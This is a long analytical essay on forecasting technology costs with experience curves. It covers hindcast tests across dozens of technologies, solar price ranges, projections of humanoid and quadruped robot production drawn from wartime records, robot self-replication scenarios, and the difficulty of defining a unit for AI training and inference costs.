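Researchers can't wait decades for results, so they use hindcasts, which test a forecasting method on past data. For a product with a recorded cost for each year from 1970 to 1990, a researcher might pretend that it is the end of 1975, fit a line to the six costs known by then and extend it to 1990. Comparing the line with the real costs gives 15 errors, one for each year from 1976 to 1990. Moving the window forward a year, to 1971–1976, gives 14 more. Repeating this until the window reaches 1984–1989 gives 120 errors from 21 recorded costs, for forecasts between one and 15 years ahead.

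The researcher scores each forecast on years left out of the fit, so a complicated formula gains nothing by following every bump in the old data. But the 120 errors provide much less evidence than 120 independent tests would, because the windows overlap and one unusual year, such as one with an oil shock, can spoil many forecasts at once.

### Six laws and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran this test on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They compared six formulas, fitting each one to all the data before each start date.

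| Law | What cost depends on | How it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wright | Experience | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Experience up to the previous year | About the same as Wright |
| Moore | The date | Close behind, slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Output in the current year | Worst at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Current output and earlier experience | Worst at long horizons |
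| Nordhaus | Experience and the date | Dropped because of large, erratic errors |

Nordhaus's formula fitted past data well but forecast badly, which is a sign of overfitting. The instability he found in his own estimates therefore extends to forecasts.

The other five laws produced 37,745 errors in total and differed little in accuracy. Their typical forecast was too high or too low by about 9% after one year, a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and a factor of about 2.8 after twenty. These figures come from the measure Nagy and colleagues used to summarise the errors, the square root of the miss in base-10 logarithms, which starts at about 0.17 and grows by about 0.025 for each year ahead. At ten years it is 0.42, which squares to 0.18, and 10^0.18 is about 1.5.

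The choice of technology affected forecast accuracy about ten times as much as the choice of forecasting law. Some of the best forecasts were for beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium, whose costs changed slowly. Technologies that improve faster are harder to forecast because their costs change less steadily. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured this across 53 technologies. The yearly change in cost typically differed from its average by about 10 percentage points where costs fell about 10% a year, and by about 40 points where they fell about 50% a year.

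### A range in place of a line

The average error across 62 technologies is of limited use in forecasting any one of them. Farmer and Lafond worked out how large an error to expect for a single technology, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) extended their method from forecasts based on time to forecasts based on cumulative production.

Both start from the latest observed cost, whereas Nagy and colleagues extended the fitted line. The difference matters when the latest cost is far from the line. Solar prices had recently risen above their trend when Nagy and colleagues made a forecast from data ending in 2009, so their forecast showed a sharp drop the next year. In the newer method, each year's change in the logarithm of cost is the change that the curve predicts plus a random shock. The next year starts from the resulting cost, so the effect of the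 shock lasts.

If experience grows steadily, the variance of the forecast error is

σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to fit the curve. The first term, τ, grows because each future year adds a new shock. The second comes from error in the slope. The slope is in effect an average of m noisy yearly changes, so its variance is σ²/m, and an error in the slope repeats every year, which multiplies its variance by τ².

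Good and bad years also tend to come in runs. To allow for this, the method multiplies the variance by (1 + ρ)²/(1 + ρ²), where ρ measures how much of one year's shock carries into the next. When Farmer and Lafond ignored these runs, their predicted squared errors were only about half as large as the actual ones.

For solar modules, the data cover 41 years, so m is 40. The experience exponent is 0.38, which is a learning rate of 23%. The logarithm of experience grows by 0.318 a year, so experience grows by about 37% a year. σ is 0.145 and ρ is 0.19. After ten years of growth at that rate, experience is 24 times as large. If the latest price is 100, the middle forecast for ten years later is 100 × 24^(−0.38), or 30.

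For the range, τ + τ²/m is 10 + 100/40 = 12.5. Multiplying this by σ² (0.021) and by 1.37 for the runs gives a variance of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.60. In a normal distribution, 95% of outcomes lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle, so we divide and multiply 30 by e^(1.96 × 0.60), or 3.24, to get the limits. There is a 95% chance that the price will be between 9 and 97.

| Years ahead | Middle forecast | 95% range |
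| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 55 | 25 to 120 |
| 10 | 30 | 9 to 97 |
| 20 | 9 | 1.4 to 55 |

Solar has one of the best-known experience curves, with four decades of data, yet the method still cannot rule out that the price will barely change in ten years. The forecast range also assumes that cumulative production grows exactly as planned, so uncertainty about how many panels the industry will make would widen it further.

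The hindcasts broadly support ranges of this width. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* used 51 technologies, windows of five yearly changes and horizons of up to 20 years. Errors for products as different as transistors and milk can be pooled by dividing each error by its predicted size, and the pooled errors spread out about as the formula predicts. The weakest part is ρ, which varies between technologies and is hard to estimate from short records. The value of 0.19 is an average that leaves out nine extreme cases. Other ways of choosing it gave about 0.4, which would widen the ten-year range for solar to between 8 and 110.

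### Forecasts and what happened next

Hindcasts are made by people who already know the outcome, so real forecasts are a useful check. Farmer and Lafond started from a 2013 solar module price of $0.82 per watt, falling about 10% a year, which gives a middle forecast of about $0.30 for 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the typical 2023 price at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, or slightly less in 2013 dollars. That is a good result, though solar is the technology that researchers in this field have watched most closely.

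Energy forecasts have more often been too pessimistic. Meng and colleagues (2021) compared expert and curve-based forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*, a summary from the European Union's research information service, reports that the middle forecasts were above the real cost in five of the six. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that the curves were still more accurate than the experts. In Farmer and Lafond's wider collection, forecasts more than about 11 years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic, although few of their records are long enough to test this. Because these biases run in opposite directions, a forecaster has no general reason to shift the middle forecast up or down.

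### Why experience and the date forecast alike

Wright's law came first in the hindcasts by a very small margin, and the researchers had given it the actual output of the later years. Someone using Wright's law today has to forecast output first, and any error in that forecast carries over to the cost forecast.

Experience curves and time trends agree because experience usually grows steadily, as it did even in the Army Air Forces' wartime purchases. The agreement can be close, as it is for solar, where multiplying the experience exponent by the growth rate of experience gives a cost decline of 0.1209 a year and fitting cost directly to the date gives 0.1213.

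Wright's law can do better only if the growth of experience varies a great deal. Variation helps to estimate the slope, because it shows whether costs fell faster in the years when experience grew faster. This reduces the slope term, τ²/m, in the error formula. Solar's experience growth is fairly uneven, with a mean of 0.318 and a standard deviation of 0.133, which reduces the slope term by 15%. But at ten years that term is only a fifth of the total variance, so the total falls by 3%.

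Even when experience growth varies a lot, the experience curve may not explain cost changes better than the date does. For six of the 51 technologies, the standard deviation of experience growth was more than two-thirds of its average. Over the whole record, the experience curve explained yearly cost changes clearly better than the date for only one of the six, titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal. The two did equally well for magnesium, and the date did slightly better for wind turbines, laser diodes, polystyrene and black-and-white televisions. Costs in those industries evidently didn't respond much to bursts of output within the year, whatever the long-run effect of experience.

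Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Alberth (2008) found that the experience curve forecast far better than a time trend when forecasts covered a set number of doublings of experience rather than a set number of years. Magee and colleagues (2016) found that costs fell at a steady yearly rate even in fields where experience did not grow exponentially. This supports forecasting from time, but they measured experience by patents. Baumgärtner and Farmer still call the best method an open question.

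Baumgärtner and Farmer also explain why the choice between forecasting by date and by experience will soon matter for solar power. If solar and wind kept growing at their present rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Forecasting by date puts solar electricity at about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while forecasting by experience, with plausible slower growth, puts it at $12 to $15. The second forecast is at least 50% higher, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either, so it may take decades of price data to tell which method was right.

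### Which technologies enter the tests

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically clear fall, among them crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity. The later study started from the remaining 53. Excluding technologies this way is reasonable for studying how technologies improve, but a forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to exclude. For several decades, American forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three, while the actual cost rose.

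The collection also includes only experience curves that someone had already published, many of which cover chemicals and come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. Few people publish a curve that doesn't fall. What's New Under the Sun adds that technologies that never become cheap tend to disappear, so they leave no long record to study. Our World in Data, a research website, says that most technologies do not follow Wright's law, and gives bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as examples.

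Farmer and Lafond's results changed little when they removed various technologies from the data, so the ranges are probably sound for products that do improve. The ranges leave out the risk that a new product won't improve, as happened with nuclear power, so a forecaster has to add that risk separately.

### Products that keep their name but change

A forecast of unit cost requires a unit that stays the same, but some units in the data changed. Television sets improved greatly over the period, so the fall in their price understates the progress. A transistor was once a separate component and is now a microscopic part of a chip. Coal power became cleaner, which raised its cost. Nagy and colleagues kept a technology only if its unit served the same function throughout, but this still allows large changes in quality. Farmer and Lafond think better units would make the forecasts more accurate.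 That is probably true on average, but it wouldn't help someone who has to forecast from the existing, flawed data.

The mix of costs in a product can also change. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of wind and solar power into parts, much as Asher had done with airframes. The price of solar modules and the cost of everything else in a solar farm have both fallen about 12% a year. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the rest of the cost of building a wind farm, including installation and permits, has not fallen at all. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore forecast that the cost of wind power will level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, whereas a single experience curve would forecast a continued fall. They suggest that turbines became cheaper per unit of power largely by getting bigger, which also made them harder to install. A test that withheld the latest years of data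 supported their forecast, but they concede that two short global series are not enough to test the worldwide trends properly.

### Slopes from early data

People most want to forecast new technologies, which have the shortest records. If the solar record had only five yearly changes, with the same slope and shocks, the ten-year range would run from roughly 5 to 180 instead of 9 to 97. Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors kept shrinking as they lengthened the data window from 4 years to 16, the longest they could test on many technologies.

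The early slope may also be systematically wrong. In *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues divided the histories of technologies into formative, accelerating-growth and steady-growth phases. The learning rate rose between the first two phases in 35 of 49 cases. The yearly fall in cost sped up in only 25 of 51, about the share expected by chance.

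One would expect this if costs fell partly with the passage of time. Suppose a cost falls 10% every year. While the industry is tiny, experience doubles every year and the learning rate appears to be 10%. Later, experience doubles every two years and the learning rate appears to be 19%. Extrapolating the early curve would then give a fall of about 5% a year, half the true rate. For a very young technology, the yearly rate may therefore be the safer guide. It is less reliable later, since the yearly fall in cost sped up in only 6 of 19 cases when growth became steady.

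Slopes can change late in a technology's life too. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launch costs, finds that the experience curve became steeper after about 2010, half a century into the industry's history. Its central forecast is that the cost will fall from roughly $3,800 per kilogram today to $300 in 2040, assuming the amount launched keeps growing at its average rate since 2010.

When forecasting the cost of a new technology, it may not be clear whose experience to count. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, examined machines that split water to make hydrogen. There are two main designs, and Chinese and Western firms make both. A forecaster could draw one curve for all of them or four curves, one for each design in each group of firms. If buyers ordered only the cheaper design, a shared curve would show the other getting cheaper too, even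 though nobody was building it. Atouife and Jenkins also tried learning rates from 15% to 25%. After five doublings, a machine that cost 100 would cost 44 at the lower rate and 24 at the higher. They recommend running several models and checking which conclusions hold in all of them.

Sievert and colleagues (2024) proposed estimating a new technology's learning rate from those of older technologies. They asked experts how complex the new design is and how much each buyer needs to customise it, then used the learning rates of past technologies with similar ratings. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that, for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped the real costs by 83 to 100%. The method is a sensible starting point when there is almost no data, but this was an easy test because the histories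 of all three technologies were already well known.

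## Applying wartime production records to robots

Humanoid robots have almost no cost history, so forecasters use records of other products to estimate how fast robot output can grow when demand suddenly jumps and how fast cost falls as output grows. Wartime factories are a natural source because robots, like bombers, are assembled from parts and can be counted. The war provides some of the best cases of output growing quickly after a jump in demand. For cost, forecasters have mostly used peacetime experience curves, and the wartime figures suggest that cost falls much more slowly.

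### Output after a jump in demand

Denain and Rivière imagined that robots suddenly become good enough for most manual work, so that demand is almost unlimited and money is no constraint. They then looked for cases in which a shock forced manufacturers to make complicated goods much faster. The table shows the factor by which yearly output grew before and after each shock, and the last column divides the factor after the shock by the factor before it.

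| Case | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| World output of small video-piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
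| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

They took a range of 1.4 to 2.2 from the cases they judged most comparable, leaving out the highest and lowest rows, rubber and drones.

Denain and Rivière's firmest robot trend is for quadrupeds, the four-legged machines that firms use for inspection and security. Factories made about 81,000 in 2025, and output had been doubling every 10 months, or growing 2.3-fold a year (2^(12/10)). Multiplying that rate by 1.4 gives 3.2-fold a year, which doubles output every 7 months, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives 5.1-fold, which doubles output every 5 months. They give a range of 5 to 8 months. Using all six rows would widen it to 3.5 to 8 months.

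This method assumes that a shock multiplies growth by similar factors in slow-growing and fast-growing industries. Six cases can't establish that, and most are programmes remembered because output rose so much. Wartime governments could also order car makers to stop making cars, which no robot company can do. On the other hand, a robot that could do most manual work might be worth more to its buyers than any product in the table. Denain and Rivière say it is unclear whether their cases are optimistic or pessimistic for robotics.

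Production of humanoid robots is growing even faster, with about 16,000 made in 2025 and a doubling time of 6 months. Denain and Rivière distrust this trend because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, but it has continued so far. At that rate, production would quadruple to about 64,000 in 2026, with about 21,000 made in the first half. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 in the first half, up close to 300% on a year earlier, which is almost exactly on trend. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) cites figures from another firm, IDC, that imply about 24,000 worldwide.

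Chinese industry bodies report much larger numbers. One counted over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) describes a report that counted more than 40,000. The growth rate is therefore better known than the level, which is uncertain by a factor of two.

### Factories and gearboxes

Denain and Rivière assumed the shock comes at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 quadrupeds a year. Three years of wartime acceleration would raise output to 10–30 million humanoids and 15–60 million quadrupeds a year. They then checked whether manufacturers could get enough factories and parts to do this.

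A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if cost is no constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Much of the first year after the shock would therefore be spent building capacity. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and between 40,000 and 120,000 workers. That is a small workforce by wartime standards, since American shipyards alone employed 1.7 million people at the end of 1943.

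The floor-space figure is unreliable because it relies on a single plant, Agility Robotics' RoboFab, which has a target of 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière assumed it would reach 60% of that, but it currently makes between 150 and 500. The figure could also understate output, because a plant under pressure can produce much more in the same space. Boeing, for example, delivered nearly five times its planned monthly output.

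Parts are a firmer limit. Most are plentiful, but a humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, the type that suits load-bearing joints. At six planetary reducers per robot, that is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if all of them go to humanoids. Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase in production is plausible after a shock, which would allow 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

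Given these limits, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, down from the 10 to 30 million implied by the historical cases alone. Their central estimate for quadrupeds is 8 to 15 million.

Even these figures may be too high when combined, because humanoids and quadrupeds both use planetary reducers. Denain and Rivière's ceiling for quadrupeds implies about four reducers per robot. Ten million humanoids and 15 million quadrupeds would then need 120 million reducers a year, but a 30-fold increase in production would supply only 90 million. The low ends of the ranges, 5 million humanoids and 8 million quadrupeds, would need about 62 million, or roughly a 20-fold increase.

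Benjamin Todd expects a faster expansion. In 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?*, he suggests that converted car factories could raise production to a billion robots within five years if robots became capable enough, though he says it could take much longer. Starting from the 2025 level, that would require roughly ninefold growth every year, about twice the fastest rate in the wartime table. Converting car plants makes this rate less implausible because it would use existing capacity, but Ford's slow start at its Willow Run bomber plant is a reason for caution. Todd also guesses that a superintelligence could run the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history, which historical records cannot test.

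### How many doublings halve the cost

In the newsletter version of *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd starts with a robot that costs about $100,000. He assumes a learning rate of 20%, the rate for solar panels, and notes that estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%. Ten doublings at 20% would reduce the cost to about $11,000, compared with $60,000 at 5% and $600 at 40%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same solar rate to 16.6 doublings and gets a 97.5% fall in cost.

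The number of doublings is also uncertain, because it depends on which robots count as experience. Fewer than 100,000 humanoids existed in 2025, even counting Pepper and Nao, two older SoftBank robots. Counting only the recent generation, the six-month trend implies about 21,000 by the end of that year. Reaching 10 million in total would take 6.6 doublings from 100,000 or 8.9 from 21,000. At a learning rate of 20%, the $100,000 robot would then cost $23,000 or $14,000, respectively. Lafond and colleagues had the same difficulty with aircraft and clothing made before the war.

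*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, applies experience curves to robots that build robot factories. If robots do all the work of making robots, and the technology stays the same, their number grows at a constant rate. If robots become twice as easy to make, the growth rate doubles. How quickly growth accelerates therefore depends on how many times output must double before cost halves. In the notation of Wright's law this is 1/b, so a learning rate of 20% means 3.1 doublings.

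Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data for robots, so they collected estimates from other sectors of how many doublings it takes for the growth rate to double. The estimates were 1 to 10 for chemicals, 1 to 2.5 for computer hardware, 2 to 10 for energy, 3 for the whole economy and only 0.2 for computer chips. Davidson and Hadshar concluded that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles, which corresponds to learning rates between 50% and 13%.

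The estimates for the whole economy, farming and chips measure experience by cumulative research spending, not units made, according to a footnote in *the industrial explosion*, the version of the article on the forum LessWrong. Davidson and Hadshar justify including these estimates by assuming that total robot research doubles whenever the number of robots does. The only estimate for robots themselves, one doubling, comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not publish its raw data.

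Another footnote cites Goldman Sachs's estimate that robot costs had recently fallen 40% a year. If experience was quadrupling every year, as the six-month doubling time implies, the learning rate was about 23%. This gives some support to the borrowed 20%, but the estimate comes from a very young industry and includes cost declines that would have happened without the added experience.

The wartime estimates are useful here because Lafond and colleagues tried to separate the effect of experience from the time trend. Their exponents imply 4.6 doublings to halve labour hours, 9.4 to halve contract prices and 18 to halve total product costs. Only the labour figure falls within Davidson and Hadshar's range, but total cost matters more for their argument because robots would also have to produce the materials and machines.

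The table shows how much this changes the forecast. It assumes that the robot population takes a year to double the first time, and that costs at the start of each later doubling determine how long that doubling takes.

| Doublings of output that halve cost | Learning rate | Where the figure comes from | Years until there are 1,000 times as many robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | Fast end of Davidson and Hadshar's range | 2.0 |
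| 3 | 21% | Whole economy | 4.4 |
| 5 | 13% | Slow end of their range | 5.8 |
| 9.4 | 7% | Wartime contract prices | 7.3 |
| 18 | 4% | Wartime product costs | 8.5 |
| Never | 0% | No learning | 10 |

Using the wartime rates roughly doubles the time estimated from the whole-economy figure. This should count as a cautious case rather than a best guess, because the evidence for prices and total costs is much weaker than for labour, and wartime designs stayed nearly fixed while robot designs change every year. The wartime exponents also leave out the time trend, which included research and other outside progress. That progress could speed up enormously if AI systems did a great deal of robot research.

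Even the bottom row shows a thousandfold increase in ten years, so the forecast depends more on the initial doubling time than on learning. Davidson and Hadshar estimated that initial doubling time at about a year in two ways. They compared the value of American factories and equipment with what they produce in a year, and they calculated how long a robot working day and night would take to earn back its cost.

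Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar figure without using a learning curve. He used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate that a fully automated economy could copy itself in about a year, or in under two years with construction delays. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for helping to suggest their first method, so the agreement is weaker support than it would be if the estimates were independent.

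Both calculations assume that robots can already do every job, and that their owners put almost all the output into making more robots. Binder finds that the doubling time rises to 20 months if the owners reinvest half the output. An economy starting from today's factories would also need several years for its first doubling. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026) note in *When will androids outnumber humans?* that there are no observations yet of how the productivity of robots that make robots changes as their number grows.

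Slow steps in the supply chain could limit how fast robot production grows. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that a new mine normally takes more than a decade to go from exploration to a feasibility study, and over four more years to plan and build. One of its authors replied that robots could double every year while their owners built eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. That answers the objection about construction time but not about exploration time. The history of synthetic rubber partly supports the objection, since the United States took four years to build that industry from almost nothing, even with unlimited political backing. Asher's argument about airframes also applies, since the parts of a robot or its factory whose costs fall most slowly would come to dominate the total cost.

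Robots may also gain from experience in a way bombers mostly did not. Tong and Manea (2026), in *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, point out that each robot at work generates data that can improve the software in every other robot. This makes a robot more useful without making it cheaper to build, so a curve of cost per robot would not show the improvement. In their model, competing firms may refuse to pool the data, because better robots for everyone raise output and lower the price. Wartime shipyards had less reason to withhold what they learned, since one government bought the ships, and its officials carried ideas between yards.

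### Would smarter designers learn more from each robot?

All these curves describe production run by human engineers and managers. In the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, a reader argued that a superintelligence should need fewer doublings to halve the cost, because it would learn faster and run fewer experiments. One of the authors replied that a superintelligence might learn ten times as much from each robot, but that this would be a one-time gain. On this view, the curve shifts down but keeps the same slope.

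Suppose humans have built Z robots when a superintelligence takes over, and each new robot then counts as ten towards experience. By the time total output has doubled, effective experience has grown from Z to 11Z. With a human learning rate of 20%, the cost per robot falls 54% over that doubling. Over the next doubling, experience grows from 11Z to 31Z and cost falls 28%. The next two falls are 23% and 22%, approaching 20%. The curve looks steeper for the first few doublings, even though the underlying learning rate has not changed.

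The author also thought that a permanently steeper curve would have strange consequences. If two designers start at the same cost, one with an exponent of 0.32 and the other with 0.64, the better designer needs only 1,000 robots to reach the cost that the other reaches after a million, a ratio of 1,000 to one. After the better designer has built 10,000 robots, the ratio is 10,000 to one. The author saw no reason why the advantage should keep growing like this.

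The reader replied that the gap between the designers would keep growing if the weaker one got stuck. A factory run by ten-year-olds might never make a working robot, no matter how many it attempted. Modern engineers can build a safe rope bridge on the first try, while earlier builders might have needed a thousand failures. The author accepted the point about plateaus but described the pattern as one curve with a ceiling for humans. The author conceded that a superintelligence might discover new methods of learning, as humans discovered the scientific method. Gradual gains from such methods could look like a steeper slope.

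*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) defines experience as the set of situations a learner already knows how to handle. In its theory, improvement follows a power law, the shape of Wright's curve, when a task contains many rare situations. If a superintelligence needs only one example of each rare fault where humans need ten, but still has to encounter each fault on the production line, the slope hardly changes, as the author argues. If it can predict most of the faults from physics or simulation, it has far fewer rare situations left to learn from production, and the reader's steeper curve becomes plausible.

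The wartime records offer a little evidence for each side. The four largest Liberty yards had very different learning rates, which suggests that organisations can differ in slope. But the yards had different cranes and layouts, and the comparison covers fewer than three doublings, so a one-time advantage could look like a difference in slope. The head start of the yards that opened later resembles the author's one-time shift. Thompson's point about how inefficiently the yards built their earliest ships raises a third possibility, that a designer who got the factory right from the start would have a lower first cost and a flatter curve, because there would be fewer early mistakes to correct.

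The wartime records don't include a manager far more capable than a human, so they can't settle the dispute. The two sides would make similar forecasts for the next few doublings. Their disagreement matters when Davidson and Hadshar extend their curves over a billionfold increase in robots, or 30 doublings, and get robot populations that double in between a few days and less than a second. The longest wartime production runs, for fighters, covered about 13 doublings.

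## What experience curves make of AI costs

Forecasters may disagree about how steeply the cost of a robot will fall, but they are all measuring the cost of one robot. AI has no such obvious unit. The largest training runs get several times more expensive every year, while the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Either could be called "the cost of AI", but an experience curve would slope upwards for the first and steeply downwards for the second.

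### What a frontier training run costs

Developers rarely publish what they spend on training, so researchers estimate it from the hardware. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, studied 41 models from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most training compute when it came out. A developer keeps its chips after a run ends, so they charged each run only for the value the chips lost while it lasted. Chips lose value mainly because better ones appear, at a rate they put at about 28% a year. For one chip, the cost is roughly

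V × (h / 8,760) × 0.32

where V is the chip's value when the run starts, h is the number of hours it runs, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the 28% yearly loss written as a continuous rate. Suppose a chip and its share of the servers and networking are worth $40,000, and the run lasts 100 days, or 2,400 hours. The run then costs about $3,500 per chip, or $35 million for 10,000 chips, plus electricity. Buying those chips would cost $400 million. The gap was even wider for GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in March 2023. Cottier and colleagues estimated $40 million for the run and $800 million for the hardware.

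On this measure, the cost of frontier training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016. Using cloud rental prices for the chips instead roughly doubled the cost estimates but gave almost the same growth, 2.5-fold a year. The growth rate is therefore better established than the cost of any single model. These figures cover only the final run. Across the whole development of four models, experiments and failed attempts raised the compute to an estimated 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. Staff, including their shares in the company, made up 29 to 49% of total development cost.

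*Trends in AI*, which Epoch AI updated in November 2026, gives a higher current growth rate for training costs, 3.5-fold a year. This fits its other figures. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives 3.4. Part of the difference from the older estimate may come from method, because leaving out Google's own chips, whose cost is harder to estimate, raised that estimate from 2.4-fold to about 3-fold.

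The difference in growth rates has a large effect on projections. Starting from GPT-4's cost of $40 million, Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Growth of 3.5-fold a year from the same starting point gives about $4.7 billion.

The cost of a frontier training run can rise without developers getting worse at training. Each run uses far more compute than the last and produces a more capable model, so the unit changes every time, as if a shipyard had recorded the labour for only its newest and largest ship each year, regardless of type. If compute per run grows 5-fold a year and cost per run grows 3.5-fold, the cost of each operation falls by about 30% a year.

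### What a given level of performance costs

The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score depends on the price of each token (a short piece of text that a model reads or writes) and the number of tokens used. A model with cheap tokens may still be expensive to use if it writes thousands of them while working out an answer.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, the full report behind the 13-fold figure, estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, about 8% of the price is left after a year, which is a 13-fold fall. Roodman and Bye give slower rates for games of skill, at 7- to 10-fold a year, and faster ones for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold. The decline also slows over time, from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

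*The Price of Progress* tracks the price of running AI models on benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025, multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged. It then fits that price to the score and the date, using only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. Prices fell 5.3-fold a year on a test of PhD-level science and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was 4.7-fold a year, but with only 13 data points, its 90% range runs from a price rise to a 32-fold fall.

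The rate of decline again varied widely around the average, depending on the level of performance. On the science test, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. A company that uses AI for easy work should therefore expect its costs to fall much more slowly than the headline rates.

Both studies find a fast decline, but *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which uses a different unit, finds a much slower one. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices and combined scores from many benchmarks into a single scale of capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token of a given model fell only about 7% a year, while the price per token at equal capability fell about 40% a year. The rates differ because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model much. They release a better one at a similar price, so an index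 that follows each model separately misses most of the improvement.

Much of the gap between 40% and 13-fold (a 92% fall) must come from what each study measures. Zhu's index covers every model on sale, while Roodman looks for the cheapest way to reach a particular score, counting the tokens used. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest token from any model above the January 2025 median for capability, which fell only 37% a year.

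Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task but could not establish whether it had risen or fallen. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so the series could not capture changes in a model's token use over time. It also included only 14 of the 87 models that had set the lowest prices in Epoch's data. The result is therefore weak evidence against the 13-fold fall.

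*The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs a hundred times as many, the total cost rises tenfold.

### Fitting the curve

These studies report price falls per year, so a forecaster has to choose a measure of experience to build an experience curve from them. The exponent b is then the logarithm of the yearly price fall divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth in experience. If experience means the compute in frontier training runs, it grows 5-fold a year, so a 13-fold yearly price fall gives b = ln 13 / ln 5, or about 1.6. Each doubling of experience then cuts the price to 2^(−1.6), or 33%, of its previous level, which is a learning rate of 67%.

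If experience is measured by the computing power of AI chips sold, Epoch puts its growth at 2.5-fold a year. The exponent becomes 2.56 / 0.92, or 2.8, and the learning rate becomes 86%. The table repeats the calculation for other units.

| Unit | Change per year | Learning rate if experience grows 5-fold | Learning rate if experience grows 2.5-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest training run | Up 3.5-fold | None: cost rises 72% per doubling | None: cost rises 158% per doubling |
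| One operation on new AI chips | Down 33% | 16% | 26% |
| Token from the same model (Zhu) | Down 7% | 3% | 5% |
| Token at equal capability (Zhu) | Down 40% | 20% | 32% |
| Fixed score on the science test (*The Price of Progress*) | Down 5.3-fold | 51% | 72% |
| Fixed score, five benchmarks (Roodman and Bye) | Down 13-fold | 67% | 86% |

One row reproduces the classic wartime figure of 20%, but this match means little because the same formula gives anything from a steep rise to a fall of 86%, depending on two choices that cannot be determined from the data.

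#### Matching the periods

The table also combines rates from different years. The 13-fold price fall covers 2023 to mid-2026, while the 5-fold growth in training compute starts in 2020. The chip figure measures sales per quarter, but experience is the total sold so far. The two grow at the same rate only if sales have grown at a steady rate for a long time, and Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales grew roughly 6-fold in 2023 and 2.5-fold a year since.

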